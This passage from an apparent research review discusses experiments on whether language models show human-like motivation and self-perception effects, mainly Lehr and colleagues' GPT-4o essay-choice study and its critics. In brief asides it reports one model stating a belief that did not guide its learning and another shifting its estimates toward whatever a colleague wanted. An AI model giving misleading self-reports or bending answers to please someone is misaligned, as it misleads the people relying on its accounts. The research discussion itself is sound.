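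Audit researchers have traditionally assumed that inducements make people concede more, although recent findings are mixed. Wang's study had no human participants, so the contrast with human auditors depends on studies that used other methods. The offers were also only implied. An explicit promise of promotion in return for a particular figure might produce a different response, as might a role with no professional code.

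### An essay written by choice or under orders

The experiments on payment are mainly evidence about what an offer communicates. *Kernels of Selfhood* (Lehr, Saichandran and colleagues, 2025) addresses autonomy and self-perception more directly by varying whether a model appeared to have a choice. People who write an essay against their own opinion often move towards the view they defended, and they move further if they believe they wrote it freely. Self-perception theory explains this difference by discounting. An order is enough to explain the essay, so a writer under orders has less reason to conclude that it reflects a real opinion.

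Lehr and colleagues asked GPT-4o to write a short essay for or against Vladimir Putin. In control conversations, it wrote about the normal distribution, a topic in statistics. The researchers then presented four questions about Putin's leadership as an unrelated task, and told the model to ignore the essay and answer from its broad knowledge. In a first study of 150 conversations, GPT-4o rated Putin much higher than in the control conversations after praising him, and much lower after criticising him.

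The second study, with 900 conversations, added the most important comparison, between prompts that offered a choice and prompts that didn't. Half the prompts told GPT-4o that it could freely choose which essay to write, but that the researchers already had enough of one kind and would find the other more useful. This is a standard way to give people a sense of choice while steering them toward a particular essay. The other half just told GPT-4o to write that essay. The ratings below are in standard deviations from the average of all conversations.

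| Essay | Rating when ordered | Difference from control | Rating with apparent choice | Difference from control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| For Putin | 0.85 | +0.95 | 1.24 | +1.24 |
| Control | −0.10 | | 0.01 | |
| Against Putin | −0.91 | −0.81 | −1.08 | −1.09 |

Comparing the choice and order conditions directly gives an effect of d = 0.98 for positive essays and only 0.25 for negative ones. But apparent choice also raised the ratings slightly after the control essay, which increases the measured effect for positive essays and reduces it for negative ones. When shifts are measured against the matching control groups, apparent choice added 0.29 to the shift after a positive essay and 0.27 after a negative one, about the same in both directions.

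About three quarters of the shift occurred even when the researchers gave the model no choice about writing the essay, whereas people usually change their views little under those conditions. Lehr and colleagues explain this part of the shift as a context-window effect. The context window is the text that a model can draw on when it writes, including the earlier part of the conversation. Since a model continues that text, several paragraphs of praise make further praise more likely.

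Lehr and colleagues argue that the essay's presence in the context window can't explain the additional shift, because the essay is there whether GPT-4o chose it or not. To check whether GPT-4o wrote more persuasive essays when it had a choice, they had Anthropic's Claude 3.5 rate all 600 essays about Putin for quality and for how positive they were. Taking those ratings into account barely reduced the effect of choice. They conclude that GPT-4o has a functional counterpart of the human self, since an effect of choice implies an agent who made the choice. They add that the behaviour is probably mimicry and doesn't indicate consciousness.

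Cummins and colleagues reject this conclusion in *Cognitive dissonance in large language models is neither cognitive nor dissonant*. They point out that seemingly irrelevant features of a prompt can change a model's answers in extreme and unintuitive ways, even if the model has nothing like a self. The choice prompts and the orders were worded differently, and that wording stayed in the context window along with the essay. Comparing the quality of the essays doesn't rule out the possibility that the wording changed the answers.

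In *Reply to Cummins et al* (2025), Lehr and colleagues say they had described mimicry all along and never claimed that the model was sentient. They also present new data, which they say invalidate the critics' evidence. The two sides seem to agree that GPT-4o doesn't feel the discomfort that many psychologists think drives the human effect, but they disagree about whether the pattern is specific enough to deserve a psychological name. Repeating the experiment with many phrasings of the choice and the order would help, because an effect caused by one phrasing should disappear with others.

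Even an effect that held for every phrasing could occur in a model without a self. In human writing, a person who agrees to praise a politician is more likely to admire him than a person ordered to do so. A network that predicts text well should therefore predict warmer opinions after a voluntary essay, whoever wrote it. Researchers could test this by showing a model a conversation in which somebody else wrote the essay, either by choice or under orders, and asking it to predict that writer's ratings. If the predictions showed the same pattern, what GPT-4o has learned about writers in general would be enough to explain its answers.

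Still, a model that inferred its own opinions in this way from its side of a conversation would have a limited functional equivalent of Bem's self-perception, which weakens the claim that networks have nothing like it. But Lehr's experiment offered no reward, and the order only limited a change of opinion, whereas the certificate reduced a liking that the nursery school children already had.

In *Stabilising Generative Models of Attitude Change*, Matyas, Cunningham and colleagues (2026) had Google's Gemma 2 play participants in three classic experiments. In one of these, first run in 1959, people do a dull task and then accept money to tell the next participant that it was enjoyable. When the researchers used the model on its own, the simulated participants did not change their attitudes in any of the three experiments.

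Attitudes changed only when the researchers made the model answer a series of questions, based on a psychological theory such as Bem's, before each action. Even then, they had to adjust the scenarios carefully by hand. A model that answers Bem's questions in order will tend to behave as Bem predicted, so the experiment shows that a language model can carry out the steps of self-perception with help. The contrast with GPT-4o could come from the model, the scenarios or the phrasing, since nobody ran the two set-ups on the same model.

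Lehr's effect sizes are very large by human standards, with d above 4 between positive and negative essays in the choice condition. Repeated answers from one model are likely to vary less than answers from different people, so the same change in opinion produces a larger d. The larger d therefore does not mean that GPT-4o is more suggestible than people.

### What a model's ratings of itself can show

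Most of the human-like results in these experiments depend on what a model writes about its own motivation or opinions. In Nahum's experiment, these self-ratings were stable and predicted choices in separate sessions. But stable ratings can come from stable knowledge about tasks rather than motivation. A model trained on thousands of complaints about repetitive work will rate such work low every time.

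A correlation between motivation ratings and performance doesn't show that motivation affected performance either. Nahum's tasks included 169 that involved physical actions and 70 that a model should refuse on legal or ethical grounds. An impossible or forbidden task can lead to both a low rating and a poor answer, without low motivation causing the poor answer. If the rating comes after the task, the model can also read what it wrote before giving it. Ratings from after the task matched the graded quality of the work slightly better than ratings from before it, with average correlations of 0.41 and 0.33, but an outside reader could have made the same improvement by looking at the answer.

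Zhou and Ackerman found that a model's preferences can be consistent and still have no detectable influence on its work. In Jose and Stastny's training experiment, a model stated and defended a belief that did not guide what it learned from reward. A model's statement that money motivates it, or that it enjoys a task for its own sake, is therefore weak evidence about how it will act, and weaker evidence about how training would change it.

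The age of the models also matters. Nahum's five models and Lehr's GPT-4o are much older than those Wang tested, and Lehr's team collected the data for the first study in October 2024. The team noticed that GPT-4o's general opinion of Putin varied between days and between accounts, so they ran the three kinds of essay together to keep this from distorting the comparison. A reaction that varies so easily in one model may not carry over to its successors. Even current models from a single company reacted differently in Wang's tests. When a colleague disagreed, Claude Opus 5.5 revised its estimates almost only upwards, while Claude Sonnet 5.5 moved in whichever direction the colleague wanted.

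### After the offer ends

Of the five main experiments, Nahum, Zhou, Belotti and Wang each compare prompts with and without an offer, and Lehr compares a choice with an order. None of them promises a model a reward, withdraws it, and then measures how much the model engages in the activity unprompted. However a model responds to the offers, the results therefore don't show whether it would do less once an offer was withdrawn.

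The free-choice measure is also hard to copy, because a language model on its own does nothing between prompts and so has no spare time to spend on puzzles. Researchers could instead promise a model payment for a few puzzles, confirm the payment, say that there will be no more payments, and then invite the model to do whatever it likes for the next ten turns. Other copies of the model would solve the same puzzles without payment or with a surprise reward at the end. These comparisons are necessary because a conversation full of puzzles might make the model more likely to continue with puzzles or to propose a change, whether or not it was paid.

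If the paid copies solved fewer puzzles, the result would look like Deci's, but it would last only as long as the model could see the earlier offer. The effect could last longer in an agent that keeps notes. Su describes personal assistants that keep a memory and a mailbox over weeks of work. Such an agent could read that a chore once earned a reward and no longer does, and might then put less effort into it. Deleting the note would undo the change, whereas a disposition weakened by training would stay weak whatever the agent could read.
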